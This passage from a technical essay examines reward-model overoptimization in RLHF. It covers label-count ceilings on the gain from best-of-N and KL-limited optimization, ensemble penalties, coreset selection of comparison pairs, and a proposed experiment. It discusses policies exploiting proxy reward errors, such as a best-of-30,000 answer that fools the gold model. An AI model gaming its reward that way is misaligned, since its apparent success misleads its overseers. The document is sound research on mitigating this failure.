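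The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may be specific to this setup. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't reach it much sooner, a result that contradicted some of their other internal results.

Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but no clean formula described how α and β changed with dataset size. A developer with m labels therefore couldn't use the curves to decide how far to optimize. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with equal test loss do equally well under optimization, whether a low loss comes from a larger model or from more data. If so, a bound on loss would be more useful than the worst-case arguments suggest, although a coreset bounds the loss on the pool, not on the new comparisons used to measure test loss.

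A developer can also optimize further with the same labels by using them more cautiously. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, and penalized responses on which the five disagreed. Under best-of-N, the gold reward did not decline up to N = 12,500, and its final value was up to about 75 percent higher than with a single proxy. Averaging the five scores did not prevent the decline when labels were noisy.

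### A ceiling set by the number of labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed the missing formula for dataset size in September 2026. The paper derived it from a simple model of choosing among responses, similar to one that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) used to study when very capable agents with imperfect objectives cause catastrophes.

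The model has a large set of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Annotators compare m pairs, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards. Then a prompt arrives, and each response suits it with probability p. (In earlier sections, p was the probability of a preference.) The policy must pick a suitable response. The starting policy ignores rewards, so it earns μ on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with divergence at most K can gain no more than

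σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pm)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. Let X be the true reward of the chosen response minus μ.

Under the starting policy, the average of exp(tX) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t > 0, because the choice does not depend on rewards. By a standard inequality, the average of tX under a policy with divergence K is then at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

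The number of comparisons, m, limits the policy's gain because they involve at most 2m different responses. Any other response has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are, so the policy can gain only by choosing a compared response. On average, at most 2pm of the compared responses suit the prompt. Let Z be the largest value of X among those that do, or zero if none is positive. Even with access to all their rewards, a policy could not gain more than the average of Z. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(tX) over these responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pm) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t limits the gain to log(1 + 2pm)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pm)).

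The second argument assumes that the reward of every compared response is known exactly, so the limit is the same for noisy and noiseless labels. The table shows this limit for p = 0.01.

| Labels | Compared responses that suit a prompt | log(1 + 2pm) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At most 20 on average | 3.04 | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | At most 200 | 5.30 | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | At most 2,000 | 7.60 | 3.90σ |

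Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raises the ceiling by 0.79σ and costs at least $11,700 at the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated. The next tenfold increase costs ten times as much and adds 0.64σ.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should set K near log(pm). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one doesn't raise the ceiling. Multiplying the number of labels by ten therefore adds about 2.3 to the recommended K, as in the rough bound for a linear reward.

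The rule is hard to apply because p is unknown. With 10,000 labels, changing p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the recommended K by about 2.3. The theory also doesn't predict when optimization starts to do harm. Its ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the labels, so the proxy is right on average under any policy. With further optimization, the gain therefore levels off instead of falling. With a real proxy that has worse errors, the gain may peak well before K reaches log(pm).

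Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of pairs can achieve a gain of at least

cσ √(min{K, log(p√(2m))}),

where c is a constant. This has the same form as the ceiling, and when K and p√(2m) are both very large, the two differ by a factor of at most about √2. For small datasets, the guarantee says little. It requires p√(2m) to be at least 4, which for p = 0.01 means 80,000 labels. With noiseless labels, the constant from the proof is at most 0.094, so the guaranteed gain at that point is no more than 0.11σ, compared with a ceiling of 3.84σ.

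### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data and generated 600 responses to each, which they split into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses the way an ideal version of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty would.

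They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(m) to the peak gains. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each of four choices of f explains in some of the tests.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log m | log m | √m | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
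| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to m or √m. They barely distinguish √log m from log m, because the two are almost linearly related for m between 600 and 300,000 (R² ≈ 0.998). With noiseless labels, √log m fit significantly better for the two larger proxies, but there was no significant difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log m fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in labels brings a modest improvement.

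In the noisy runs, 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Two annotators making independent errors at this rate would agree on 55 to 66 percent of pairs, depending on how the errors were spread. The 63 percent agreement that Bai and colleagues measured falls in this range, so the amount of noise was realistic. The fits were looser in these runs, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 for √log m. The 97 to 99 percent range in the paper's abstract covers only the noiseless runs.

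These fits support the shape of the curve much more than the explanation for it. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain in this test, because the test used new responses that annotators had never compared. The proxies could produce gains only by learning features that old and new responses share, which the model doesn't include. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize between prompts. But the fits leave a and b free, so they don't test whether any particular p predicts the right gains.

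The experiment also varied the number of prompts and the length of training along with the number of labels, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Aouad and colleagues increased m by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so training lasted one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest.

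The assumption of normally distributed rewards seems less important. Gold scores for four sample prompts were all skewed, with longer tails toward bad responses. The proof of the ceiling only requires that the upper tail of the rewards be no heavier than a normal distribution's, and rewards skewed this way can still meet that condition.

Replacing people with a gold model is a bigger concern. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 finally picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. A policy that exploits such mistakes looks successful in the experiment. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, so a proxy could match the gold model better than it matches human judgment.

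### What the choice of pairs can change

Under this model's assumptions, the ceiling applies to any m comparisons chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Weighting the comparisons makes no difference, because the reward model still depends on the same m labels. The same ceiling therefore applies to uniform sampling, Lewis weights and D-optimal design, and a better coreset theorem can't raise it.

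The next table, calculated from the model, shows the best possible gain from at most 10,000 noiseless comparisons with no limit on K. The choice of pairs can determine how close a policy gets to that gain.

| Pairs compared | p = 1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs with no response in common | 0.56σ | 0.56σ |
| Every pair among 141 responses | 2.63σ | 0.46σ |
| Every pair within each of 181 groups of 11 responses | 1.59σ | 1.49σ |
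| Ceiling | 4.45σ | 3.26σ |

A response that has won its only comparison is on average 0.56σ better than a typical one. Adding more separate pairs produces more winners that look equally good. Comparing every pair among 141 responses identifies the best of them, which works well if every response suits every prompt. If only 1 percent of responses suit a given prompt, the 141 include on average 1.4 suitable ones. Regrouping the pairs into smaller groups then raises the gain in this example from 0.46σ to 1.49σ without any more labels.

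The data ceiling holds even when the choice of pairs depends on earlier labels, although the theorem assumes it doesn't. Earlier labels contain no information about a response that hasn't been compared yet, so each new response still has an average reward of μ when it enters its first comparison. At most 2m responses can be compared, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Adaptive selection can get closer to the ceiling. With p = 1, a knockout tournament of 10,000 noiseless comparisons finds the best of 10,001 responses, for a gain of 3.85σ.

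When a coreset is built from a fully labeled pool, the choice of comparisons also carries information. Suppose p = 1 and annotators have compared every pair among 447 responses, about 100,000 comparisons in all. A developer who has seen these labels could keep only one comparison, in which the best response beats another. A reward model trained on it would rank that response first, for a gain of about 3.0σ, while the ceiling for a single comparison chosen without seeing labels is 1.48σ. The relevant ceiling for a coreset of a labeled pool is the one for all n labels, since annotators had to provide all of them.

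When responses share features, a reward model can exceed the ceiling. Suppose the true reward is proportional to a single normally distributed feature. One noiseless comparison shows whether more of this feature is better or worse, which is enough to rank every response, including new ones. Best-of-1,000 then gains 3.24σ from one label, again compared with a ceiling of 1.48σ. Real rewards depend on many features and real labels are noisy, but the example shows that the ceiling does not always hold for reward models that generalize. Good selection might help them more than the model allows, since a well-chosen comparison can improve the scores of responses that annotators never saw.

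### The missing experiment

Neither study tested a coreset. Aouad and colleagues added prompts in a fixed order that didn't depend on rewards, and Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without comparing ways of choosing it.

Shen and colleagues ran the closest published test, a comparison that included the 2016 coreset method. Their best-of-500 test corresponds to a K of about 5.2 by the usual formula. They did not vary N to find where the gold reward peaked for each rule, or check how closely the loss on the selected comparisons matched the loss on the pool. Zhao and Jun did not test a coreset, and their best-of-8 test corresponds to a K of about 1.2. *ActiveUltraFeedback* did not optimize a policy against a learned reward.

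An experiment that connects coreset guarantees to overoptimization could work as follows:

1. Generate 300,000 pairs of responses and have a gold model label them all, with realistic noise. Hide the labels from any rule that is supposed to select pairs without them.
2. Represent each response by about 50 fixed features, so that a strict coreset can be smaller than the pool.
3. Select between 1,000 and 100,000 pairs by uniform sampling, Lewis weights and D-optimal design. Include a coreset built with all the labels, to separate savings in labels from savings in computation. Draw from the same prompts at every size.
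4. Train a linear reward model on each selection, with and without the coreset weights.
5. Search for the parameter setting where the loss on the selected comparisons differs most from the loss on the pool. This gives a lower bound on the true ε.
6. Apply best-of-N to new prompts for N from 1 to about 8,000, and record the highest gold reward and the K at which it occurs.

The main question would be whether ε predicts the peak gold reward better than the number of labels or the test loss does. If μ is 3, the formula dμ/ε² gives an ε of about 0.39 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.04 for 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. That range is wide enough to include 0.104, the value below which the loss bound rules out a constant reward when annotators pick the better response 75 percent of the time.

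The test would need many prompts, because the differences are probably small. With p = 0.01, doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the ceiling by only 0.21σ, so a selection rule as good as doubling the labels might gain about that much. If the difference between two rules varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ, the average difference has a standard error of 0.09σ with 128 prompts and 0.03σ with 1,000.

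The computation is manageable because every reward model can choose from the same stored responses. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A developer could then ask people to compare the responses chosen under the best selection rule with those chosen under uniform sampling, to check that the improvement doesn't come only from imitating the gold model's mistakes more closely.
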